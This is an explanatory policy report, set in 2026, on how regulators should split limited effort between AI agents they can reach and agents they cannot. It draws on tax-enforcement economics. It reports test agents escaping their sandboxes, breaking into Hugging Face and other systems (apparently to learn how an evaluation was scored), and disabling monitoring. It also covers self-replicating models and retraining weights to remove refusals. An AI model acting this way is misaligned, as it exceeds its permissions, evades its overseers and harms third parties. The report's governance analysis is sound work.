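# Allocating oversight effort between governable and ungovernable AI agents

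## What makes an AI agent governable or ungovernable?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, answer customers, compare prices and buy things. An overseer is any body that supervises agents, such as a regulator, an online platform, or a company with agents of its own. Some agents work for a person or firm that the overseer can inspect, fine or order to stop. Others work for someone the overseer cannot find or has no power over, and a few may eventually work for nobody. No overseer has enough staff to deal with every agent, so each has to decide which group to deal with first.

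Suppose a financial regulator can afford one more inspector and estimates that 1,000 agents trade in its market. Licensed banks run 800 of them, and the other 200 trade through accounts whose owners the regulator has not identified. A coverage-first policy puts the next unit of effort into bringing outside agents under the rules, so the new inspector would pursue the 200. A severity-first policy puts it into the most serious risks among agents already within reach, so the inspector would look inside the banks for the few agents that could do the most damage. Both policies concern only the next unit of effort, so a regulator could sensibly follow one this year and the other later.

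### Agents and their principals

Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with whatever tools are available, observing the result, and starting again. It does not count a system without that loop as an agent. The loop lets a system change its approach halfway through a task, which makes it useful but also makes its conduct hard to specify in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for agents, defines them more broadly. Its definition includes drones, robots, and any agent that another agent creates, including copies, so the number of agents can grow without any person deciding that it should.

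A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and whom an overseer can hold to account for it. The term comes from the law of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that, in American law, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software cannot consent in that sense, so the doctrine fits AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because it directs attention to the party who can pay a fine or obey an order, neither of which a program can do in a way that a court would recognise.

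### Four things an overseer needs

To govern an agent fully, an overseer must be able to detect it, trace it to a principal, exercise authority over that principal, and stop the agent. An overseer can lack any one of these abilities while having the other three.

Detection fails when an agent does not identify itself. A shop may set up separate entrances for human customers and their agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that an undeclared agent can use the human one, and that the puzzles websites use to screen out machines stop capable agents less and less often. The problem exists inside organisations too. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they do not present this as a measured result.

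Tracing fails when an overseer can see what an agent did but cannot find out for whom. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link between an AI system's action and a human principal "thin identity", and compare it to the rules requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. In their hypothetical case, set in 2030, a householder lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

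An agent can also outlive its owner. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents that run on blockchains, which are shared records maintained by thousands of independent computers. Such an agent can hold its own money and pay for its own computing. If the owner dies or loses the digital keys, the blockchain doesn't record the change, and the agent keeps running. Hu and Fangting write as speculative designers and treat a population of ownerless agents as a prospect, but some of the machinery already exists. Spore.fun, which started in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats the agent with no identifiable human owner as the hardest case in AI accountability.

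Authority fails when the overseer knows who the principal is but has no power over them. The usual example is an agent that someone runs from another country. Legislators can write rules that reach abroad. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based, and to systems whose outputs people use inside the Union. But a European regulator may still be unable to collect a fine. A foreign company with European customers and bank accounts has a good deal to lose by ignoring one, while an anonymous operator with neither has almost nothing at stake. Authority can also be spread too thinly at home when one company builds the underlying model, a second builds the agent, and a third puts it to work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on disclosure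 by providers do not deal adequately with responsibility split in this way.

A cloud company can switch off an agent on its own servers, but this fails when the agent runs on hardware that no provider controls. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, tested whether small models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A small model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Small models still made mistakes when they had to carry out all the steps in sequence, while stronger ones, from GLM-5.2 upwards, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026. A population of self-replicating models might take days to double, but no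 one could shut it off from a central point. This is a forecast from laboratory tests, and they do not report such a population outside the laboratory.

### Where the boundary lies

An overseer can sometimes manage without all four. A cloud company that notices a harmful agent can cut it off without learning who owns it. A regulator that knows the owner can order the owner to switch the agent off, even without access to the machine it runs on. The enforcement boundary therefore separates agents whose conduct an overseer can observe and correct, directly or through a principal, from agents whose conduct it cannot. Agents inside the boundary are governable, and those outside it are ungovernable at present, whether or not someone could bring them inside.

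That last condition covers very different cases. The owner of an unregistered trading agent may only need to fill in a form, whereas a program that copies itself across television boxes may never come under oversight. An overseer that treats the two alike will misjudge what a coverage-first policy can achieve.

Coverage is the share of agents inside the boundary, which is 80% in the regulator's case above. That figure is less certain than it looks, because the total has to include agents the regulator has not detected and because agents are hard to count. For example, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals for them. Reid and colleagues, who report these numbers, read them as some evidence that people had fabricated identities. The numbers would also fit 17,000 people running nearly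 ninety agents each, in which case most of the agents would have an owner. Anyone reporting coverage for such a population should say what they counted.

Governability is also a matter of degree. An overseer may detect an agent three months late, or trace it to a company but not to a person. An agent that looks impossible to stop may only be very difficult to stop. Hu and Fangting recall that halting The DAO, a rogue program on a blockchain, in 2016 took a disputed change to the entire network. An agent inside the boundary may also be hard to govern. Kolt argues that the ordinary remedies for a wayward agent, such as monitoring and enforcement, may work badly on systems that act at great speed and scale for reasons no one can interpret. That would apply even to an agent whose principal is in the regulator's own city.

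Whether an agent is governable also depends on who is trying to govern it. If a customer runs a shopping agent on a laptop, the customer can stop it by closing the laptop. The shop can only turn the agent away, and only if it recognises it. The card company may know who is paying. A consumer regulator has legal power over both the customer and the shop but never sees the purchase. These four parties would give different answers if asked whether the agent is under control, and they could all be right.

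### Three tiers of control

In the Gradient Institute's framework, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. The tiers show how control declines as agents start to interact with agents from elsewhere.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. For example, an insurer that runs its own claims agents sets their goals and permissions, keeps the logs, tests the whole system and can switch it off. Errors can still pass from one agent to the next, and staff cannot read everything at the speed the agents work, but the insurer can step in without anyone else's permission.

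Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting and accept common rules, which they may negotiate among themselves or take from a host such as an online marketplace. Each organisation still controls its own agents but can no longer act alone on the whole system. It cannot inspect another member's agents, and its records cover only its own systems. Once one of its agents has made a binding commitment to another organisation or sent it data, the organisation cannot reverse this alone. It has to rely on the agreement, including its terms on liability and disputes, and on whoever runs the shared infrastructure, and these remedies work only as fast as people and courts can act.

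In open environments, agents meet on the public internet without even common rules, and no one verifies unfamiliar ones. No party has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to enforce a shutdown across them. Commercial platforms can give identifiers to the agents they host, but people who run agents on their own machines have no equivalent source. Groups of organisations can voluntarily adopt shared standards, but these apply only to those who join. Each organisation therefore controls only its own agents. A careful one can limit what its agents may do and treat everyone they meet as a possible adversary.

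Reid and colleagues say that an organisation's decisions about deployment, not technical capability, determine which tier it enters. This is mostly right, though their own warning about customers qualifies it. A bank may build a service agent for human customers and believe that it governs the whole system. If a customer then connects their own agent, the system includes an agent that the bank does not govern, even though the bank made no decision to include one.

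The tiers classify settings, so they do not correspond exactly to governable and ungovernable agents. A bank's agent on the open internet is still governable by the bank, and perhaps by the bank's regulator, but it is opaque to every stranger it deals with. Reid and colleagues also assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in each interaction. Their analysis therefore considers agents with no operator mainly as a hazard to agents that have one.

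### A narrower technical meaning

Some engineers use "ungovernable" for a property of the model itself. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) defines a model as governable on a given task if a monitor can detect an error before the model commits to its output, and can then correct it. The model is ungovernable if neither is possible, in which case it gives the wrong answer fluently, with no warning signal in its internal activity. Ruddell looked for such signals in a handful of small, older models, too few to show how common the problem is.

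An agent can be governable in one sense and not in the other. A licensed bank could run a model that gives no warning before it errs, and the regulator could still fine the bank. An untraceable fraudster could run a model whose errors would be easy to catch if anyone could observe it. The choice between coverage-first and severity-first depends on the overseer's reach. Ruddell's property matters indirectly, as one reason an agent within that reach may still be dangerous.

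### The case for each policy

Supporters of a coverage-first policy point out that rules do little about agents they do not reach. Blycha and colleagues argue that their proposed registry would largely benefit the registered population, so the reduction in harm across an economy would grow with the share of participants who register. They have an interest in that conclusion, and there are no results yet from the simulation meant to measure the size of the effect. Arbel and colleagues give a more general reason. When a human ought to be liable, identifying that person has to come first, so every later penalty depends on work that a severity-first overseer postpones. Supporters can also argue from timing, since Reid and colleagues expect shared infrastructure for open environments to be cheaper to build now than after large populations of agents have settled in, when it may be impossible to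 add.

The severity-first case begins with what an overseer can change. The overseer already has names, records and legal powers for governable agents, so a day's work on them can end in a correction, whereas a day spent on ungovernable ones may yield only an account number that can't be traced to anyone. *No One to Blame* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for this, arguing that governance should identify where accountability is unachievable and direct its efforts to where they can be effective. A few powerful agents may also account for much of the danger, and some of those belong to well-known companies. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models, whose principal was already known, broke into outside systems because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

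Governable and ungovernable agents are not isolated from each other. Leakage occurs when stricter oversight inside the enforcement boundary pushes activity outside it. For example, a trader facing new inspections might move an agent to an anonymous account. General deterrence occurs when a sanction affects those who did not receive it, such as when one bank's fine leads another to rein in its agents.

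## Which agents can overseers reach today, and where do serious incidents start?

In December 2026, overseers reach AI agents mainly through the companies that build or use them. Most of the laws overseers rely on predate today's agents and deal with products, commerce or personal data. An agent usually falls under these laws because the company running it has legal duties.

### What the law covers

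The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk of losing control of a model, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, carry out evaluations, request access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff in July, and the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers.

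Lawyers disagree about whether these powers extend to a model that is still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers go further and read the research exemption as excluding tests from the Act. The Commission says that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Even if the Commission is right, some of the remedies fit badly, since withdrawing a model from the market achieves little if the company never put it there. The best-known incidents of 2026 all happened during tests, so the AI Office could lack authority over a developer at the time of an accident even when the developer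 is easy to find.

The United States relies more on general law. In June 2026 legislators circulated a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would set up a registration framework and make the national consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main authority over agents that serve consumers. When the news site Forkast described the draft, Congress had not enacted it, and federal officials had not yet applied their existing tools to the behaviour of agents in use. Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey define price-setting devices so broadly that their pricing laws are unintentionally beginning to cover agents.

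The FTC can sue any company for unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September a senior official said the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for the harm if those tests lead to real hacks. He also wants the country to look to existing laws before writing new ones. On that view the company is responsible for what its agent does, but Ferguson was speaking in an interview, and a court might disagree.

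California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already made a similar argument in court. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November under two laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law obviously depends on whether a company has released a product, so the European argument about testing may not matter in a Californian court.

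In Britain, a single deployment can concern four regulators. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, takes the example of a retail assistant from a paper by the regulators' joint forum. The assistant could raise questions of data protection for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), financial regulation for the Financial Conduct Authority, online safety for Ofcom, and consumer law for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that deploy agents, so a shop can't assume that compliance is the developer's responsibility.

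The ICO has been the most active of the four on agents. In October 2026 it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and, in some cases, reached outside systems. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also asked companies for evidence by 20 November to inform a statutory code. The themes include security, logging and the identity of the "controller", the party that decides how and why to use personal data and so must answer for misuse (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). If the ICO still needs evidence on who the controller is, it may not know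 which of several companies to pursue when an agent mishandles someone's data.

The ICO's wider programme on AI developers is a working example of a severity-first approach. In 2025 it chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten have since made or promised changes, and the ICO is investigating the eleventh, xAI, separately. One of the ten is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. DeepSeek's promises to the ICO do not bind people who already run their own copies of its models.

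### Who is outside

An agent that runs on an open-weight model on its operator's own machine can still be inside the enforcement boundary. If the operator is a hospital, for example, it has an address and a regulator. The agent is harder to reach when the operator is anonymous or in a country where the overseer has no power, because no developer or cloud company controls the operator's access to it. A recall can stop new downloads from the official source, but it does not delete the copies people already have.

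There is no reliable count of these agents. Download figures would be a poor substitute, because someone who downloads a model may run a thousand agents on it or none. A census of operators would require finding the people whom overseers cannot find now.

Agents that hide their identity from websites are also hard to count. A website can count only the agents that declare themselves and those it catches, which gives a minimum. The rest appear in its records as human visitors. Many of these probably belong to ordinary customers whose bank or internet provider could identify them immediately, so others could reach these agents even though the website can't. An overseer that counted every undeclared agent as ungovernable would therefore greatly overestimate the number that are.

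Self-sustaining agents, which pay for their own computing, are the hardest to bring under oversight. Spore.fun shows that people have built the parts, but it's one project, and there is no count of how many such agents exist or how many cover their own costs. They are hard to count even though blockchains publish every transaction, because a wallet's record doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it. Researchers have so far reported self-replication only in laboratory tests.

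The only large figure available is the count of agents on Moltbook, which covers a single website and may include fake accounts, so nobody can calculate coverage for a country or even an industry. A coverage-first overseer could report how many agents it had registered, but not whether the number of unregistered agents had grown faster. A severity-first overseer has a shorter list to work from, most of it drawn from events in 2026.

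### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

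The damage was modest for an attack on that scale. Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) saw the motive slightly differently in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, which is compatible with Hugging Face's account if OpenAI meant its own customers.

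According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days after the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that, during experiments, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes the safeguards it builds into its public models.

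An earlier escape attracted much less attention. In May, OpenAI models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages to programmers. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

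California alleges a longer list of victims, including databases of code that many applications depend on, public information websites, and foreign government databases of sensitive health records. It also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to important systems inside OpenAI. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026), from a local San Francisco outlet, adds schools, small businesses and American public agencies at every level to the list. These claims remain unproven. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the July attack.

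Other laboratories have had similar accidents. In Anthropic's case, a model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed credentials, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise.

In these accounts, victims, developers and other third parties discovered the incidents, and regulators came in afterwards. Overseers could then do a good deal because each agent had a principal they could identify and locate. The Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin says these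 requests were part of a wider set covering, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A judge could instead count, for example, the people the company misled, and reach a far larger sum. The orders are probably worth more to the public than the fines, but they would have to be broad. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in Soares that a provider can always say it has shut down the offending model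 and moved on to another.

Overseers' power over a company has not given them a full picture of what its agents did. OpenAI acknowledged to Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 occasions, or 28 by Focal News' count. The California Attorney General complains that the company otherwise answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. So the state knows roughly how many incidents there were but says it does not know what happened in most of them.

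These events also complicate the idea that the incidents started inside the enforcement boundary. For two and a half days in July, no overseer was observing the 700 agents, and it seems their principal wasn't either. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Throughout the attack, overseers could reach the company but not its agents. To prevent another such attack, a severity-first overseer would therefore have to spend much of its effort on detection inside companies it already regulates, which is also a kind of coverage work.

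### What the record leaves out

We can't tell from the known incidents whether the gravest risks come from a handful of well-known companies. Outsiders could have caused just as much trouble without our knowing, since an incident involving an outsider is much less likely to become known. The companies are still a plausible source of the gravest risks, because they have the most capable models, test them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, and can run hundreds at once.

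For an incident to enter the public record as an AI incident, someone has to notice it, recognise an agent's part in it, trace the agent to a principal and publish the result. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion there, and OpenAI could confirm from its own records whose agents were responsible. If an anonymous operator's agents had done the same thing, Hugging Face might have recorded an ordinary break-in by an unknown attacker. There would also have been nobody to ask about other incidents, and the figure of 80 exists only because California could send its questions to a company.

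To see how large this effect could be, suppose that agents inside the boundary and agents outside it each cause 100 equally serious incidents. If companies disclose inside incidents at the rate implied by OpenAI's figures, 27 in 80, the public learns of about 34. If investigators correctly trace 5% of the outside ones, an illustrative number since nobody has measured the real rate, the public learns of 5. Then 87% of known incidents come from inside, even though the true share is half. The inside figure could also be too low, since OpenAI can only acknowledge the escapes it knows about, and it missed the largest one until the victim called.

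The distortion is probably smaller for the worst incidents. If an agent emptied a bank or shut down a hospital, the public would hear about it whoever was responsible, though investigators might never learn that an agent had done it. Overseers could reduce the bias by starting from victims instead of developers. They could sample serious intrusions and work out how many involved an agent and whose it was. Some cases would stay unsolved, but overseers would know how many, which they can't learn from lists of company disclosures.

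### How long dangerous capabilities stay inside

Even if the most dangerous agents are within overseers' reach today, open-weight models may soon give similar agents to people beyond it. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap in cybersecurity alone, which is more relevant here because the incidents were all break-ins.

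If a closed model with the abilities that OpenAI's agents used in July had been publicly available that month, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in January or February 2027, based on Epoch's lag. The true date is probably later, because both estimates start from models that the public can use, whereas the July agents ran on experimental versions. The California Attorney General says that the models OpenAI is now developing are drastically more advanced than those on the market. The laboratories' head start is therefore the measured lag plus the time they keep a model to themselves, and there is no public figure for that time.

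An outsider with a comparable model could not immediately launch a comparable attack. Running 700 agents for two and a half days takes a lot of computing power, which a laboratory already has and an anonymous operator must buy, rent or steal. But the laboratories' agents were trying to do well in a test, and the known harm to Hugging Face's customers was access to five datasets. A criminal might do more damage with a weaker agent by telling it to steal money or hold a hospital's records to ransom. Safeguards would not necessarily prevent such a crime, because someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The outsider's copy may then be closer to the stripped-down version that OpenAI allegedly tests than to the product it sells.

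Overseers have been slow by comparison. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and California filed its suit almost four months later, on 16 November. Any court order would come later still. The gap before the suit alone is longer than Raschka's overall lag and more than half of Epoch's lag for cybersecurity. An overseer that waits for an incident before pursuing the developer may win its case only after the same abilities have become available to download. It could use those months to help likely victims prepare, but the order would control only one of many sources of the danger.

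The severity-first argument is therefore strongest for abilities that no open-weight model has matched, because an order to a few companies still covers almost everyone who has them. Once an open-weight model matches an ability, the argument weakens each month. For anything open-weight models could already do in the spring of 2026, an overseer has little reason to assume that it can reach the worst agents.

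## How should a fixed budget be divided in theory?

When an overseer with a fixed budget sends an inspector to look for unregistered agents, it loses that inspector's work on the registered ones. Tax offices face the same choice. Romanov (2003), in *Costs and Benefits of Marginal Reallocation of Tax Agency Resources*, points out that a new aim does not necessarily come with more money, so pursuing people outside the tax system usually means taking staff off work on those inside it. Economists have modelled several versions of this problem, mostly for tax evaders and polluters. Their results are easier to compare after looking at a simpler model with only two policies, searching for unregistered agents and inspecting registered ones.

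### A model with two uses of effort

The model in this subsection is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature. Let n be coverage, the share of agents inside the enforcement boundary. Each inside agent causes an expected harm of h per year, and each outside agent causes k. Average harm per agent is then

n × h + (1 − n) × k

One unit of effort might be one inspector for a year. If the overseer spends it on severity, h falls by d, but a share m of all agents leaks out of governance. If the overseer spends it on coverage, a share g of all agents becomes governed, and each of these causes h instead of k.

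Severity effort therefore saves about n × d and loses m × (k − h) on the agents that leave. Coverage effort saves g × (k − h). Severity effort is the better choice when

n × d > (g + m) × (k − h)

This is a first-order approximation, since it credits the improvement d even to the few agents that have left.

Suppose two markets both have 70% coverage. In each, an outside agent causes a harm of 10, a unit of coverage effort brings in 3% of agents, and a unit of severity effort drives out 2%. In the lax market, oversight of inside agents is poor, so h is 6 and another inspector can cut it by 0.5. In the strict market, h is already 2 and another inspector can cut it by only 0.1.

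| | Average harm at the start | After one unit of severity effort | After one unit of coverage effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax market (h = 6, d = 0.5) | 7.20 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| Strict market (h = 2, d = 0.1) | 4.40 | 4.49 | 4.16 |

Severity effort works best in the lax market but is counterproductive in the strict market, where the agents that stay improve by only 0.1 each, while the harm from each agent that leaves rises from about 2 to 10.

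Average harm can also be written as k − n × (k − h). The second term is the amount by which oversight reduces average harm. It equals coverage, n, multiplied by the difference that oversight makes to an agent, k − h. Bringing an agent under oversight is worth only that difference. A registry that signs up thousands of agents and never checks on them has a k − h close to zero, so it achieves almost nothing however fast it grows. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's 700 agents had an identifiable principal but no effective supervision, and extending supervision of that quality to more agents would have achieved little.

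Because the two factors multiply, each kind of work makes the other more valuable. Suppose the overseer of the lax market has ten units of effort to divide, and d, g and m stay fixed. Putting all ten into severity would reduce average harm to 5.50, and putting all ten into coverage would reduce it to 6.00. The best split is six units for severity and four for coverage, which would reduce it to 5.10. An overseer that allocated one unit at a time would start with severity. After four units, h would be 4, coverage would have fallen to 62%, and the next unit would reduce harm equally whether it went to severity or coverage.

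Assuming constant returns overstates what both policies can achieve, especially coverage. Ten units of coverage effort would take this market from 70% to 100%, but a real overseer could not expect to find the last outsider as easily as the first.

### Ghosts and cheats

The least familiar quantity in the model is m, the share of agents that stricter oversight drives out. Tax economists have a theory of it. They call people who file no tax return "ghosts", and mostly ignored them for a long time. The standard model dealt with cheats, who file a return but declare too little. *Searching for Ghosts* (Erard and Ho, 1999) added the option of not filing.

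In their model, a person compares two gambles. Someone who files pays the cost of preparing the return, chooses how much income to declare, and risks an audit and a penalty. Someone who doesn't file avoids that cost but runs a separate risk of discovery, with its own penalty. If filing costs nothing and the risks and penalties are equal, the person is indifferent. So people are more likely to become ghosts when filing is more burdensome, or when the tax office audits filers more often or punishes cheats more heavily. They are less likely to when the office finds more ghosts or punishes them more heavily.

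For example, suppose a person owes $100, the penalty is half of any unpaid tax, and filing a return takes $5 worth of time. The tax office audits 10% of returns and catches 14% of ghosts, the people who don't file. Filing a return that declares nothing costs $20 on average, and not filing costs $21, so a person who cares only about money files and cheats. If the office doubles its audits of filers to 20%, cheating on a return costs $35, while not filing still costs $21. To keep this person filing, the office would also have to catch more than 23% of ghosts.

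m therefore depends partly on the overseer's own choices. If the overseer puts all its effort into registered agents, it widens the gap between the risk inside the boundary and the risk outside, and more principals leave. Putting some effort into searching outside would bring agents in and discourage others from leaving. The simple model includes only the first benefit, so it undervalues coverage effort.

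Erard and Ho also consider effects over time. A ghost who starts filing gives the tax office a current address and a reason to ask about earlier years. In the United States there is no time limit on back taxes and civil penalties for people who never filed, so a ghost may stay hidden to avoid liability for those years. The operator of an unregistered agent might likewise avoid registering if it would expose a year of past conduct. People who have already filed are easier to find if they stop, which suggests that an agent brought in this year may stay in later without further effort, a benefit that a comparison of one year's gains would miss.

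The tax analogy fits some principals better than others. A self-employed builder who stops filing can keep the same customers. A bank that moved its agents to anonymous accounts would risk its licence, so m is probably close to zero for banks. It could be much higher for individuals who run open-weight models at home and have little to lose by disappearing.

How an overseer chooses whom to inspect also matters. Cowell and Gordon (1996), in *Auditing with ‘ghosts’*, model firms that can sell legally, sell partly off the books, or go underground and become "ghosts". They compare the revenue a tax office raises by auditing at random with what it raises under a cut-off rule, where it audits every firm that reports sales below a certain level and no others. The cut-off rule makes more use of what the office knows, and earlier models without ghosts favoured it. But when firms can go underground,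 random audits can raise more revenue, because a firm that would have to declare the cut-off amount to avoid an audit may prefer to become a ghost.

The *Discussion* (1996) published with the paper in Fiorentini and Peltzman's volume gives an Italian example. In 1992 Italy made small businesses report at least a minimum income. Those that earned less had to pay first and then prove it through a long procedure. The *Discussion* cites this as support for the view that audit policy creates ghosts, though one reform without a comparison group is weak evidence.

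A severity-first policy that relies on self-reported risk is vulnerable to the problem Cowell and Gordon describe. If an AI overseer inspected every agent registered as high-risk and no others, owners of high-risk agents would have a strong reason to describe them as something else or not to register them at all. Under a severity-first policy, the overseer could instead choose its targets using information that owners do not control, such as reports from victims, or add some random inspections.

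They studied how to audit firms when ghosts exist. Yaniv (2003), in *Auditing ghosts by prosperity signals*, considers how to audit the ghosts themselves. A tax office knows nothing about a ghost's income, but it can see who owns a villa. Some villa owners are retired people who bought their villas years ago and owe no tax. Everyone knows the office's policy, and a ghost can hide by living in an apartment.

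Suppose again that the tax is $100 and the penalty is half the tax. If a ghost values a villa at $120 more than an apartment, moving to an apartment to avoid the tax isn't worth it. If the office audits two-thirds of the villa owners who filed no return, the ghost will pay the tax and keep the villa. If the villa is worth only $60 more, no audit rate will make the ghost pay voluntarily, and a rate above 40% will make the ghost move to an apartment, where the office finds nothing. To collect anything, the office then has to keep the rate at 40% or lower, and it may do worse than if it had picked non-filers at random.

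For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a villa is probably a large amount of rented computing power. An overseer could ask cloud companies about unregistered heavy users. Operators who need that much computing power would find it worth registering, while others would move to smaller machines. Yaniv counts the move to an apartment as a loss because the office wants revenue, but an AI overseer wants to reduce harm, and an agent confined to a small machine may well do less of it.

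Romanov argues that when searching for ghosts and catching more cheats would bring in the same revenue, a tax inspector is generally better used on the cheats, because complying costs a ghost much more than it costs someone who already files. This favours severity-first, but only if the expected gains are equal. But Romanov also warns that if a group visibly escapes tax, honest taxpayers come to see the system as unfair and some of them copy the group. Neglecting outsiders can therefore cause leakage too. The simple model undervalues coverage in this second way because its inside agents leave only in response to severity effort.

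### Leaving some agents outside on purpose

Leaving some agents outside the system can make sense. Most tax systems deliberately leave some people out, because collecting a small amount of tax can cost more than it is worth. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, analyse this for firms. They assume that the government pays the same fixed cost for each firm it taxes, whatever the firm's size, and can see every firm's output for free. It can then exempt firms below a chosen output.

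But some firms just above the line will shrink to get under it, leaving a gap in the range of firm sizes, the "missing middle" of the title. Dharmapala and colleagues show that if an industry's taxes bring in only a little more than they cost to collect, the best policy still exempts a substantial number of firms. A very low cut-off that only a few firms would use makes things worse, because those firms give up almost as much in lost production as they save in tax.

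Dharmapala and colleagues also find that if the government taxes every firm in an industry, it should charge each one a fee equal to the cost of administering its taxes. The equivalent for agents would be a registration fee that covers the cost of supervision. This seems sensible in their model, which has no ghosts (people who don't file at all), but in Erard and Ho's model any extra burden on people who file is a reason to stop filing. An overseer that expects principals to hide should probably pay for the registry some other way.

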